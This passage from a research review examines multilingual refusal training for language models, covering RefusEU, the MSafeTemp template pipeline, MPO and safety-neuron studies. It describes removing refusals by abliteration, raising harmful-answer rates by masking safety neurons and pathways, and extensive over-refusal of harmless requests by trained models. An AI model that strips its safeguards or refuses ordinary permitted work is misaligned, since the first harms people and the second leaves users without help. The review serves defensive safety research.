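The balanced mix contains 12 times as many items as the English one, so the two runs differ in the amount of training as well as the number of languages. Each run went through its data three times. If each computing node had four processors, as the reported settings suggest, each update of the 70B model used 48 items, so the English-only run made about 180 updates ($3 \times 2{,}889 / 48$) and the balanced run about 2,170. The 8B runs used half as many processors, so the English-only 8B model received twice as many updates as its 70B counterpart. The larger model may have done badly in Slovenian partly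 because it received so few updates.

At 70B, the rates in the low-resource languages fall steadily as the training set grows, which fits this explanation. But the rate drops from 2.86% in the mix without English to 0.77% in the balanced mix, although the two differ by only 2,889 items. Most of this drop comes from Polish, where the rate was 8.25% without English and 0.55% with it, even though both mixes contain the same Polish refusals. Krasnodębska and colleagues report a single run for each mix, so ordinary variation between runs could be responsible.

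A balanced set of 2,889 items, or about 240 per language, would separate the two effects. Dang and colleagues' results suggest that the number of languages would still matter, because spreading a fixed total over more languages helped. However, they tested only one model and did not measure refusal.

### Restoring refusal and teaching it

Both RefusEU models had safety training before abliteration removed their refusals. Abliteration targets one direction and leaves the rest of the network largely unchanged. Zhao and colleagues, who studied harmfulness and refusal as separate signals, found that fine-tuning a model to comply hardly changed its internal harmfulness signal. The RefusEU models may likewise still have recognised harmful requests in Czech or Latvian, in which case English DPO only had to reconnect that recognition to refusal. A model that has never learned to refuse would have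 to learn both the recognition and the refusal, and English data might carry over less well to other languages. Shen and colleagues started from a model without safety training and found far smaller gains.

The paper describes its 8B starting model as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without refusals, but links to a model called NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated. The starting model also differs from the original Llama model in more than refusal, since it answered Slovak prompts in Slovak only 73.8% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original. At 70B, the model without refusals kept to the user's language as well as the original did. The 8B and 70B experiments may therefore differ in more than size, and the first row of the results table may not be a fair reference for the 8B runs. The figures in that row are also uncertain, because the paper gives the original 8B model's rate in Polish as 2.25% in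 one place and 13.21% in another.

The two classifiers that filtered the training data also judged the trained models, with GPT-4o mini deciding when they disagreed. The models may score better than they would with an independent judge, because they were trained on refusals that these classifiers accept.

### Training in one language at a time

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model separately on each of the 12 languages, with the same number of items each time, so differences in training set size don't affect the comparison between source languages. For each language, the table shows the attack success rate in that language of the model trained on it, the rate of the English-trained model in the same language, and the average rate over all 12 languages of the model trained on that language.

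| Training language | Own language | English-trained model, same language | Average over 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| French | 1.1% | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| German | 1.2% | 1.7% | 5.8% |
| Polish | 3.4% | 2.0% | 8.1% |
| Spanish | 0.8% | 0.4% | 8.3% |
| Czech | 1.2% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| Slovenian | 1.6% | 2.1% | 10.8% |
| Italian | 4.7% | 2.9% | 10.8% |
| Slovak | 5.0% | 3.6% | 11.2% |
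| Portuguese | 4.9% | 0.4% | 11.5% |
| Lithuanian | 5.0% | 3.4% | 15.1% |
| Latvian | 8.1% | 6.2% | 20.8% |

Among single languages, English refusals were the most effective fine-tuning data. In seven of the other 11 languages, they worked better than refusals in the language itself. Latvian refusals helped least, leaving a rate of 35% in English. These results suggest that a developer who can afford data in only one language would do well to choose English, even for users in Latvia.

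The researchers report that refusal transfers better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. Some of the figures support this. The Slovak-trained model gave harmful answers less often in Czech (4.6%) than in Slovak, and the Portuguese-trained model did so less often in Spanish (2.1%) than in Portuguese. But the Italian-trained model gave harmful answers to 12.4% of Spanish prompts, and the German-trained model to only 3.4%. Refusal transferred poorly between the two Baltic languages, Lithuanian and Latvian, with harmful answer rates of 13.8% and 18.0%. Relatedness seems to matter less than how well the model handles the source language.

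### The language of the answer

A refusal in English protects against harm, but a Slovak speaker who knows no English can't tell why the model won't help. The table shows how often the 8B models replied in the user's language to the harmful test prompts. The averages are calculated from the per-language figures because two of the paper's averages do not match them.

| 8B model | High-resource | Low-resource |
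|---|---|---|
| Original, with refusals | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Refusals removed | 97.4% | 84.4% |
| English only | 87.2% | 49.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 92.4% | 69.3% |
| All except English | 76.3% | 63.9% |
| Balanced | 66.7% | 70.3% |

After English-only training, the 8B model answered in the user's language about half the time in the low-resource group and only 23.4% of the time in Slovak. Part of its low attack success rate may come from switching to English for harmful requests, which lets it use the refusals it has just learned instead of refusing in a language it handles less well. Krasnodębska and colleagues likewise warn that making small models keep to the user's language can reduce safety. The model trained on the mix without English fits this explanation less well, since it used the user's language more often than the English-only model but gave slightly fewer harmful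 answers.

Fine-tuning a model on refusals in a language did not guarantee that it would answer in that language. The balanced model answered only 22.3% of French prompts in French, although its training set contained 2,889 French refusals. The English-only model did so for 95.1%. The 70B models, by contrast, answered in the user's language at least 98.9% of the time after every kind of training, except for the balanced model in Italian (86.1%).

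Among the open models that Krasnodębska and colleagues tested for comparison, GPT-OSS-20B was the safest, giving harmful answers less than 2% of the time in each of the 12 languages. It almost always replied with the same English apology, which is nearly perfect behaviour if only harmful answers are counted.

### Harmless requests and general knowledge

Every prompt in the RefusEU training set is harmful and every chosen answer is a refusal. To keep ChatGPT from refusing too much, Deng and colleagues made 70% of their examples ordinary requests. The RefusEU mixes include nothing to prevent over-refusal, and the main test has no harmless prompts, so its attack success rates cannot distinguish a model that refuses only harmful requests from one that refuses everything.

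The closest available check is a set of 50 ordinary tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence or writing a polite request. GPT-OSS-120B scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how correctly they fulfilled the task. In the low-resource languages, the original 8B model averaged 2.67, the balanced model 1.71 and the English-only model 1.14. If these scores are right, the 8B model's good safety result after English-only training came with almost no ability to do simple tasks in the same languages. At 70B, the original model scored 4.01, the balanced model 3.31 and the English-only model 3.48.

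The scores may contain copying errors, since the fluency and correctness scores are identical to the second decimal in all six low-resource languages for the 8B model without refusals, and in all six high-resource languages for the mix without English. Repeating the test and also counting refusals would show whether the low scores come from over-refusal, answers in the wrong language or poor writing.

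The models' general knowledge hardly changed. On Global MMLU, which is available in nine of the 12 languages, plus Chinese and Korean, the 8B model's average score was 52.35% before training and between 52.04% and 52.36% after it. The 70B model scored 72.97% before training and between 72.73% and 72.88% after it. The largest drop in any single language was about 0.7 points. As in Faruna's tests, these exam scores don't measure over-refusal.

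The quality of the refusals in the training data also matters. Zhang and colleagues (2026, cited by Lemofouet and colleagues) trained open multilingual models to imitate the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini. Resistance to jailbreaks improved in high- and low-resource languages, but only after they filtered out ambiguous refusals. When they left those in, jailbreak success rose by up to 16.6 points.

### Languages outside Europe

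The low-resource languages in RefusEU are not very poor in data. Polish is in class 4 of Joshi and colleagues' scheme, together with Russian and Korean. The original Llama-3.1-8B scores 42% on the Lithuanian version of Global MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. In Aziz and colleagues' tests, the same model scored 25.3% in Yoruba. Training on English refusals can draw on more existing ability in Lithuanian than in Yoruba, so the 3.29% that English-only training achieved at 8B is a poor guide to what it would achieve in Yoruba.

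Results from training on several high-resource languages also vary with the model. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), Gemma-2-9B had an attack success rate of 1.16% on translated AdvBench prompts after such training, while Qwen3-8B had 5.88% on those prompts and 23.39% on MultiJail. Developers who want refusals in the target languages need data in those languages, so Neuwinger and colleagues set out to generate it automatically for dozens of languages.

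### Fine-tuning for other purposes

Companies often fine-tune a safe model further for a task such as customer service in one language. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines how this affects refusal when the new data is harmless. Compliance with harmful prompts increased up to fourfold in some settings, depending on the languages of both the new data and the test. Training in a language other than English often changed the model's internal representations less than training in English, but it could still make the model comply too readily or refuse too much. General ability scores did not reveal these changes. A company that fine-tunes a model on Italian support conversations and checks refusals only in English could therefore miss a large change in Italian or in a third language.

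## Making multilingual safety data by translation and localisation

A developer who wants to train a model to refuse in Yoruba or Welsh needs harmful requests in those languages, and very few exist. Researchers translate English prompts, pay native speakers to write new ones, or have language models fill in translated templates.

Neuwinger and colleagues ran the largest test of templates so far, training open models on their MSafeTemp data. In the instruction-tuned versions of Apertus-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average attack success rate over about 60 languages fell from 10–22% to 1–3%. Rates also fell in 16 languages outside the training data, though least reliably in Hausa and Zulu. Over-refusal fell in Apertus, barely changed in Llama and rose sevenfold in Olmo.

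### Why the data is scarce

Human testers rarely cover low-resource languages on a large scale, because few native speakers are available to write harmful prompts and hiring them is slow and expensive. Machine translation is cheap, but it keeps the references in the English original. A prompt about an American militia keeps that subject when translated into Amharic, and a model trained on it learns nothing about the groups and slurs that matter in Ethiopia.

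Language models could adapt the prompts, but Neuwinger and colleagues report that the models often refuse to translate or rephrase harmful text. The refusal rate depends on the model and the text. Refusals were rare with Zhou and colleagues' short requests but a bigger problem with the Swiss court passages.

Poor translations can also make a dataset less useful than a smaller, cleaner one. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi study in which 40,000 filtered translations aligned a model at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. They also cite LionGuard 2, a content filter for Singapore, which performed worse when its developers added naively translated training data.

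### Prompts written by native speakers

The Aya red-teaming dataset was an early attempt to avoid translation. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues paid native speakers to write harmful prompts in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino. The writers also translated their prompts into English, categorised the harms and labelled each one as global or local.

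People everywhere recognise a global harm as harmful, such as a request for help building a bomb. A local harm takes cultural or historical knowledge to understand fully. For example, a nickname that mocks the victims of a massacre may look harmless to a reader who has never heard of the massacre. Translated English prompts mostly cover global harms, so a developer who trains a model only on those prompts has no reason to expect it to refuse requests involving local harms.

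The dataset covers no sub-Saharan African languages, and some models now rarely fail on it. Before Neuwinger and colleagues trained them further, Apertus-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to between 0.7% and 2.1% of the Aya prompts, compared with 10% to 22% of the translated HarmBench prompts. These rates are not strictly comparable, because the two tests use different judges and developers may have trained on the public Aya prompts.

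Some projects use native speakers only to check what a model has written. Lemofouet and colleagues describe CultureGuard, which uses language models to generate culturally adapted prompts, filters them with a safety classifier and has native speakers validate them. The team used the resulting 386,000 samples in nine languages to train a guard model, a separate classifier that flags harmful text. On non-English benchmarks, it outperformed guard models trained on translated English data. A guard model can block harmful text, but it does not teach the chat model to refuse.

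### How MSafeTemp fills a template

MSafeTemp, released in October 2026, separates the few words that make a request harmful from the rest of its wording, so a model can translate the rest without seeing a harmful request. One of the original prompts, or seeds, asks for a message encouraging students to bully a classmate. The table shows a simplified version of this seed, with a harmless ending invented for illustration.

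| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Template | Write a message encouraging GROUP to join in the ACTIVITY for PERSON |
| Harmless items | GROUP = the neighbours, ACTIVITY = surprise party, PERSON = a retired teacher |
| Result | Write a message encouraging the neighbours to join in the surprise party for a retired teacher |

1. **Extraction.** Google's Gemma-4-31B finds the shortest phrases that carry the harm, usually one to three words, and replaces each with a slot named after its type. A judge model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, checks that the template makes sense on its own and is otherwise faithful to the seed.
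2. **Translation.** Gemma translates the text around the slots and leaves the slot names in English. If the judge finds a mistake, Gemma corrects only the faulty passage, up to three times. It also writes two paraphrases, so each seed has three templates per language.
3. **Filling.** Gemma writes five harmful versions of each template, or up to 15 per seed and language. It also writes harmless versions and, where a local reference fits, localised harmful ones.
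4. **Judging.** The judge checks each finished prompt for harmfulness (or harmlessness), language, coherence and faithfulness to the original framing.

In the third step, Gemma writes out the whole sentence, because pasting phrases into a template would often break the grammar. In German, for example, "a retired teacher" is *ein pensionierter Lehrer* as a subject and *einen pensionierten Lehrer* as a direct object.

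The judge gives a separate yes or no on each criterion, and code combines the answers. In an earlier version, the judge gave an overall verdict and sometimes described a prompt as harmful in its reasoning but then returned the opposite verdict.

Templates keep harmful text out of the translation step, but Gemma still has to write harmful prompts when it fills the slots. It did so nearly every time. The pipeline produced at least 94% of the intended number of harmful prompts, and the judge rejected only about 1% of those that Gemma wrote. Safety-trained models evidently write harmful questions more readily than they answer them.

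For localised prompts, Gemma first writes a "cultural card" for each language, listing local groups, organisations, events and sensitive concepts, typically 37 items in all. The judge then decides which slots an item can fill without changing the sense of the request. It found a match for only about 28% of templates. In one Swiss German prompt about refusing to hire older people, localisation changed the target to asylum seekers accused of "welfare tourism", a phrase from Swiss politics.

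This process turned 2,500 seeds from WildGuardMix into 1.84 million prompts in 44 languages. Neuwinger and colleagues used the prompts from 2,000 seeds for training and kept those from the other 500 for testing. They also used the HarmBench prompts only for testing. The dataset is somewhat less varied than its size suggests, because each WildGuardMix seed accounts for about 740 prompts that make much the same request.

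### Matched harmless prompts

A model trained only on refusals can learn to refuse prompts because of their template. If every training prompt that begins "Write a message encouraging..." is paired with a refusal, the model can lower its loss by refusing all requests of that form. Adding harmless prompts from the same template, paired with answers, penalises this shortcut, because the model can then only use the filled-in phrases to tell which requests to refuse.

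The pipeline sorts the harmless versions into two kinds. "Direct" prompts are safe to answer in full, and only these count in the over-refusal rate. "Bounded" prompts have a legitimate purpose, but a complete answer would reveal something dangerous, so the training data contains answers that leave out the dangerous detail.

Harmless prompts were harder to make than harmful ones. The judge accepted only 52% of the candidates for WildGuardMix and 61% for HarmBench. About three quarters of the rejected HarmBench candidates were still unsafe, because changing the nouns in a request for help with a crime often produces a request for help with a different crime.

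The researchers also added 25,000 short, ordinary requests, such as one-sentence instructions to write or explain something. Without them, nearly all the short requests in the safety data would have had refusals as responses. In the final mixture, harmful prompts with refusals made up 10.5% of the training weight, harmless prompts with answers 16%, and general instructions 73.5%.

### What training on MSafeTemp did

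The researchers first ran supervised fine-tuning on the mixture. The fine-tuned model then wrote several answers to each prompt, the judge model labelled them, and the researchers ran DPO on pairs of the model's own better and worse answers. After supervised fine-tuning, Apertus-8B rarely complied with harmful prompts, so 91% of its 58,272 pairs came from harmless ones, and DPO mostly taught it to answer those.

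The table gives averages over the HarmBench languages. Each cell shows the rate for the developer's released chat model, then the rates after fine-tuning and after DPO. The last column is the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in English.

| Model | Attack success | Over-refusal | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 3.0% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 50.3% → 51.4% |
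| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% → 3.0% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 13.5% → 6.0% | 80.2% → 72.8% → 72.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 4.3% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 75.6% → 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 1.7% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 67.9% → 68.5% |

Fine-tuning produced most of the reduction in harmful answers, and DPO mostly reduced over-refusal. Olmo's over-refusal rate rose tenfold in the first stage despite the matched harmless prompts. These prompts may have limited the increase, but every run included them, so their separate effect is unknown.

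Training on older safety data can reduce attack success even further. On MultiJail, Llama-3.1-8B gave almost no harmful answers in any language after training on RefusEU, compared with 0.9% outside English after training on MSafeTemp. But MultiJail has no harmless prompts, so it cannot show whether the RefusEU-trained model also over-refuses more.

Training on MSafeTemp also reduced the models' general ability. Llama lost 15.5 points in mathematics and 8.4 on MMLU. Neuwinger and colleagues call the loss on MMLU modest, which fits the other models better than Llama. They suspect that the general instructions in the mixture partly caused the decline, and one ablation supports this. When training started from the pretrained Apertus-v1.5, safety data alone barely changed the mathematics score (from 67.6% to 66.8%), while the full mixture lowered it to 58.0%. In the older Apertus-8B, however,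 the score fell by about five points with or without the general instructions.

The general instructions also reduced over-refusal that the matched prompts did not detect. The pretrained Apertus-8B refused about 13% of the matched harmless prompts after fine-tuning on either version of the data. On a separate set of 750 harmless cybersecurity questions, it refused 38.7% after training on safety data alone and 4.6% after training on the full mixture. A low over-refusal rate on prompts from the same templates is therefore weak evidence that a model will answer other kinds of harmless requests.

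The choice of starting model mattered less. Attack success ended between 1.3% and 1.5%, and over-refusal between 4.9% and 7.7%, whether training began from the pretrained Apertus-8B, its developer's partly trained version or the finished chat model.

### Results by language

The rates differ widely between languages, which the averages don't show. Each cell in the next table gives the rate before training and after both stages. The last four languages were not in the training data.

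| Language | Apertus-8B, attack success | Apertus-8B, over-refusal | Olmo-3-7B, attack success | Olmo-3-7B, over-refusal | Llama-3.1-8B, attack success | Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 7.4% → 0.7% | 13.8% → 4.0% | 13.2% → 1.4% | 5.3% → 14.6% | 10.6% → 1.0% | 5.2% → 2.5% |
| Swahili | 13.9% → 1.4% | 7.1% → 10.5% | 20.3% → 1.0% | 0.3% → 45.1% | 16.8% → 2.6% | 5.8% → 5.6% |
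| Yoruba | 26.7% → 1.2% | 0.0% → 27.3% | 15.7% → 2.6% | 0.6% → 9.7% | 20.4% → 2.4% | 0.0% → 14.7% |
| Amharic | 31.8% → 1.3% | 0.0% → 4.3% | 5.8% → 23.1% | 0.6% → 0.0% | 15.3% → 3.6% | 0.0% → 4.5% |
| Catalan | 16.6% → 1.0% | 5.3% → 3.8% | 17.7% → 1.8% | 2.5% → 12.3% | 12.3% → 1.1% | 3.4% → 3.2% |
| Welsh | 9.3% → 1.3% | 3.4% → 10.2% | 4.1% → 2.6% | 5.4% → 7.2% | 10.7% → 1.7% | 2.9% → 13.3% |
| Hausa | 11.1% → 6.9% | 3.8% → 0.0% | 19.4% → 6.0% | 1.2% → 13.7% | 8.7% → 3.6% | 10.4% → 7.7% |
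| Zulu | 12.4% → 9.7% | 3.3% → 0.0% | 16.7% → 3.2% | 0.3% → 10.1% | 26.9% → 6.4% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

In Yoruba, Apertus at first answered a quarter of harmful requests and later refused a quarter of harmless ones, although its average over-refusal fell. Llama shows the same pattern to a lesser degree. Some of these rates are imprecise, because the over-refusal rate in at least one language is based on fewer than 30 answers.

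The success rate of attacks on Olmo in Amharic quadrupled after training, even though the training data included Amharic. This may be because Olmo's Amharic was too poor to be harmful before training and somewhat better afterwards.

Unusable answers also seem to affect the starting rates for Apertus. In an earlier run on the same model, which scored every reply, attack success was 4.9% in Amharic and 9.6% in Yoruba, far below the 31.8% and 26.7% in the table. The table's figures come from a later run that counted only replies the judge could score. If that explains the gap, most of the original model's Amharic replies were unusable, and a high share of the rest were harmful.

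### The 16 languages outside the training data

The held-out languages are Armenian, Basque, Belarusian, Bosnian, Catalan, Galician, Georgian, Hausa, Icelandic, Irish, Luxembourgish, Maltese, Nepali, Urdu, Welsh and Zulu. The table compares average attack success in these languages with the average in the 43 non-English languages used for training.

| Model | Training languages | Held-out languages |
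|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that training on the data produces refusal behaviour that transfers across languages, rather than only covering languages one by one. The results support this conclusion for most of the 16 languages. Some held-out languages have a close relative in the training data, as Bosnian does in Croatian, but Apertus improved just as much in Basque and Georgian, which have none.

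Hausa and Zulu are the exceptions. Without them, Apertus's average attack success rate over the held-out languages is 1.4%, close to the rate in the training languages. Attack success in Zulu fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%, even though the training data included Swahili, a related language. Yoruba and Amharic started with much higher rates and fell to just over 1% over the same training. So for Apertus, examples in the language itself seem to matter most in the languages where the model is weakest, which are also those where examples are hardest to get.

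The experiment cannot show how much the multilingual data contributed to the transfer, because no reported run used only the English prompts. In the RefusEU experiment, English refusals alone restored most of an 8B model's safety in European languages. An English-only run on the same models would show whether the gain in Catalan came from the other 43 languages or would have happened with English data alone.

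### How far to trust generated prompts

The safety specialists who rated MSafeTemp's labels disputed "harmless" labels far more often than "harmful" ones. They judged 19% of the "harmless" labels wrong and were unsure about another 12%. Such errors inflate over-refusal rates and can also affect training, which rewards a model for answering those prompts. The training risk is lower than these percentages suggest, because GPT-OSS-120B checked the answers as well as the prompts, and a careful answer to a doubtful question can still be safe.

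The raters scored the prompts highly for naturalness (4.43 out of 5) and cultural fit (4.46), though naturalness was only 3.4 in Greek, compared with 5.0 in English and German. Ten of the 11 rated languages were European, and the other was Chinese. Nobody rated the prompts in Yoruba, Swahili or Amharic, where Gemma's writing is probably weakest and the cultural cards are most likely to contain mistakes. The researchers reviewed the cards by hand only for the few languages they knew.

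GPT-OSS-120B chose the better and worse answers for DPO, and a model of the same family then scored the results, so the trained models may partly have learned to produce answers that this family rates highly. On a sample of answers, two judges from another family agreed only moderately with the original judge about harm (kappas of 0.40 and 0.46). They still found large improvements in Apertus-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, of 6.5 to 17 points, compared with the original judge's 8.4 to 13.7 points. They also classified many of the refusals added by fine-tuning as partial or hedged answers, so the over-refusal after the first stage may be less severe than the table suggests.

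Localised prompts were again not consistently harder to refuse than translated ones. Before training, they succeeded more often against Olmo-3-7B (27.3% vs 21.9%) but less often against Llama-3.1-8B (13.1% vs 15.8%). They were included to broaden coverage, but every run used them, so it is not clear whether they improve training.

Localisation in MSafeTemp is also narrower than what the Aya annotators called local harm. It changes the names in a request that still comes from an English collection. The localised slots in all 43 languages use only 2,317 different items. The pipeline drops prompts whose harm does not fit into a few short phrases, which excludes harms that arise only from a combination of innocent-looking parts. Questions like the Hausa ones about toxic local products are missing too, because every seed is a harmful request.

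## Training only the components that languages share

Safety data is scarcest in the languages where models most need it, so some researchers have tried to reuse a model's existing safety behaviour in English. Some methods change the training objective to make the model's behaviour in other languages match its behaviour in English. Others update only a small part of the network, which seems to produce refusals in several languages.

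In published comparisons, these methods reduce harmful answers much more than DPO does. On Gemma-2-9B, the best one cut the average attack success rate on MultiJail from 12.32% to 2.29%. But the comparisons combine results from different papers and different amounts of training data, and nearly all the methods need translated examples. When researchers trained the same components on English data alone, the results conflicted, and Qwen3-8B still gave harmful answers to 23.39% of MultiJail prompts.

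### Matching the English reward gap

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, start from the reward gap, which measures how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one. (They are a different group from the one that separated harmfulness from refusal.) For a prompt $x$ with a safe answer $y_w$ and an unsafe answer $y_l$, the gap is

$$RG = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w|x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l|x)$$

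where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. Dividing by length matters because harmful answers tend to be longer than refusals, and a longer text has a lower total probability. A gap of 1 means that the tokens of the safe answer are on average about 2.7 times as probable as those of the unsafe one.

The researchers measured the gap on 100 English preference pairs and their machine translations. The table shows the gap, with the attack success rate on the same prompts in brackets.

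| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 (9%) | 2.32 (0%) | 1.87 (13%) |
| Chinese | 0.36 (22%) | 0.69 (9%) | 1.81 (9%) |
| Arabic | 0.60 (15%) | 0.76 (4%) | 0.78 (20%) |
| Korean | 0.29 (50%) | 0.44 (14%) | 0.69 (21%) |
| Bengali | 0.04 (55%) | 0.42 (24%) | 0.14 (69%) |
| Swahili | 0.05 (57%) | 0.41 (26%) | 0.20 (98%) |

In Bengali, Llama barely prefers the safe answer. Each model generally gives more harmful answers in languages where this preference gap is smaller. The gap is less reliable for comparing models, since a gap of 0.69 corresponds to harmful answer rates of 9% in Gemma and 21% in Qwen.

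MPO, short for multilingual reward gap optimization, trains the model to reproduce the English gap in the other languages. Its first loss term is

$$L_1 = \left(\beta\, RG^{t} - RG^{d}\right)^2$$

averaged over the training pairs. $RG^t$ is the gap in the target language under the model in training, and $RG^d$ is the gap for the same pair in the dominant language, usually English, under a frozen copy of the model. With $\beta = 1$, a Bengali gap of 0.04 and an English gap of 1.58 give a loss of 2.37. If training overshoots to a Bengali gap of 2.0, the loss is 0.18 and the next update narrows the gap again. DPO has no such stopping point, because it always rewards a stronger preference for the chosen answer.

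The second term protects the model's abilities in the dominant language:

$$L_2 = \left\|h^{d} - h^{d}_{ref}\right\|^2$$

Here $h^d$ is the model's activation at the last token of an English prompt, and $h^d_{ref}$ is the frozen copy's activation at the same token. The total loss is $L_1 + L_2$.

MPO needs a little data in each target language. Zhao and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the prompts and both answers of 100 English pairs into six languages, which gave 700 pairs including the originals. With these pairs, MPO cut Llama's average attack success rate on six languages of MultiJail from 31.91% to 5.98%, while DPO cut it to 14.65%. The difference was largest in Swahili, where MPO cut the rate from 37.78% to 10.79% and DPO only to 37.14%. The researchers counted only meaningful refusals as safe, so these figures are closer to compliance rates than to strict attack success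 rates.

The method depends heavily on a good reference language. When the gap of a weaker language replaced the English gap, Llama's average rate was 16.99% with Arabic and 58.20% with Bengali. With Bengali, the rate was far above the untreated model's, and harmful answers to English prompts also became more common. A target gap near zero trains the model to have almost no preference between safe and unsafe answers. Chinese worked better than English as the reference for Qwen2.5-7B, which also has a large gap in Chinese.

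Without the formula's division by length, Llama's average rate was 45.13%, again worse than no training. Without the second loss term, the model was slightly safer (4.87%), but its average score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, fell from 5.25 to 4.86.

MPO also reduced harmful answers in English, from 14.60% to 2.22%. This is harder to explain because neither term trains the model toward a larger gap in English. If $\beta$ is below 1, training pushes the gap in the target languages above the English gap, and some of that increase may carry over to English.

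### A loss that makes languages consistent

In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that pairing every target language with English takes a lot of resources when there are many languages. They propose a multilingual consistency loss, an extra term that developers can add to safety training in a single language. The term makes the model's representations of the same input in different languages more collinear, meaning that they lie closer to a single line through the origin. The vectors $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ are collinear although one is twice as long, while $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 1)$ are not.

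Collinearity is a looser condition than the identical activations that Li and colleagues aimed for with their learned safety prompt. It does not constrain vector length, so the consistency term alone would not correct a harm signal that points in the right direction but is too weak. The term compares prompts, so it needs only translated prompts, whereas MPO also needs translations of both answers.

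Bu and colleagues report better multilingual safety across several model architectures and alignment methods, with limited impact on general ability. In *One Anchor for All*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) later tested the loss on models that accept images as well as text. The table shows its effect on attack success rates for requests where the harm is mainly in the text.

| Model | Six languages in the training data | Four other languages |
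|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 26.8% → 10.6% | 33.0% → 8.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 14.7% → 5.0% | 18.6% → 9.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 18.4% → 10.1% | 21.3% → 14.6% |

The other four languages are Arabic, Norwegian, Finnish and Russian, which all have far more digital text than Yoruba. Shi and colleagues tested the loss as a baseline for their own method, so they may have tuned it less carefully than its inventors would have.

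### Finding shared safety neurons

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for the parts of the network that produce refusals. They define a neuron as one row or column of the weight matrices in the attention components. In each language, they used 802 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 1,000 ordinary prompts paired with normal answers. The importance of a neuron $N$ is the average distance that the model's output moves when the neuron is switched off:

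$$I(N) = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \left\|LLM(x) - LLM_N(x)\right\|$$

For each language, the researchers took the top 3% of neurons in every layer for harmful prompts and excluded those that were also in the top 3% for ordinary prompts. They call the rest that language's safety neurons. Its shared safety neurons are those that are also safety neurons in English, so Thai and Bengali can each share a different set with English.

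Most of the top neurons handle language in general. Of the neurons that were important for ordinary prompts, 91% to 95% were also important for harmful ones, which leaves well under 1% of a layer as safety neurons. These overlaps conflict with one of the paper's main claims, that languages with less data have fewer safety neurons. If the lists for ordinary and harmful prompts each contain 3% of every layer, the average overlap of 94.7% in English leaves 0.16% of the neurons and the 91.0% overlap in Bengali leaves 0.27%, so Bengali should have more safety neurons than English.

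### From neurons to pathways

*Who Bridges Safety?* extends this approach to the connections between layers. It ranks neurons in the feed-forward components by multiplying each neuron's activation by its gradient, which estimates how much the neuron contributes to the text of a refusal. It then keeps the top 3% for harmful prompts, excluding any that also matter for ordinary prompts.

The researchers then connected safety neurons in neighbouring layers by co-activation and by propagation. Two neurons co-activate if they tend to be active on the same harmful prompts, and more consistently than on ordinary prompts. To measure propagation, the researchers replaced a neuron's activation on harmful prompts with its average on ordinary prompts and recorded how much each safety neuron in the next layer changed. They kept a connection if the change was clearly larger than the changes caused by random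 neurons and at least 5% of the receiving neuron's normal activation. A language's safety pathways combine both kinds of connection, and its shared pathways are those that also exist in English.

The paper defines its co-activation threshold inconsistently, so anyone repeating the procedure would first have to settle the definition. It describes the threshold as a difference of 1.5 between two correlations, but an appendix calls the same quantity a ratio. A ratio is more plausible, because thousands of neurons passed the threshold. Correlations range from −1 to 1, so almost no pair of neurons could reach a difference of 1.5.

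### Masking the components

Both studies tested whether the components they had found cause refusals. They disabled those components, then disabled an equal number of random ones for comparison. The table shows attack success rates on MultiJail. The starting rates differ because the averages cover different languages.

| Components | Model | Nothing disabled | Random components disabled | Chosen components disabled |
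|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safety neurons | Qwen3-8B | 19.9% | 22.5% | 52.4% |
| Shared safety neurons | Qwen3-8B | 22.1% | 23.1% | 34.0% |
| All safety neurons | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.5% | 34.3% | 67.5% |
| Shared safety neurons | Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1% | 36.5% | 40.7% |
| All safety pathways | Qwen3-8B | 43.9% | 45.1% | 77.4% |
| Shared safety pathways | Qwen3-8B | 43.9% | 44.1% | 79.0% |
| All safety pathways | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9% | 41.2% | 61.2% |
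| Shared safety pathways | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9% | 41.1% | 53.7% |

Disabling random components barely changed the rates, so the chosen ones contribute to refusals. The evidence that the shared ones matter most is mixed. Zhang and colleagues write that disabling the shared neurons causes a collapse comparable to disabling all safety neurons, but in Llama, disabling the shared neurons raised the rate by only 5.7 points, while disabling all safety neurons raised it by 36. Based on these figures, most of the safety neurons' effect on refusal comes from those that the other languages do not share with English.

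The shared pathways had a much larger effect. In Qwen, disabling this subset did slightly more damage than disabling all the pathways. Disabling more of the network may garble some answers, which a judge would then not count as harmful.

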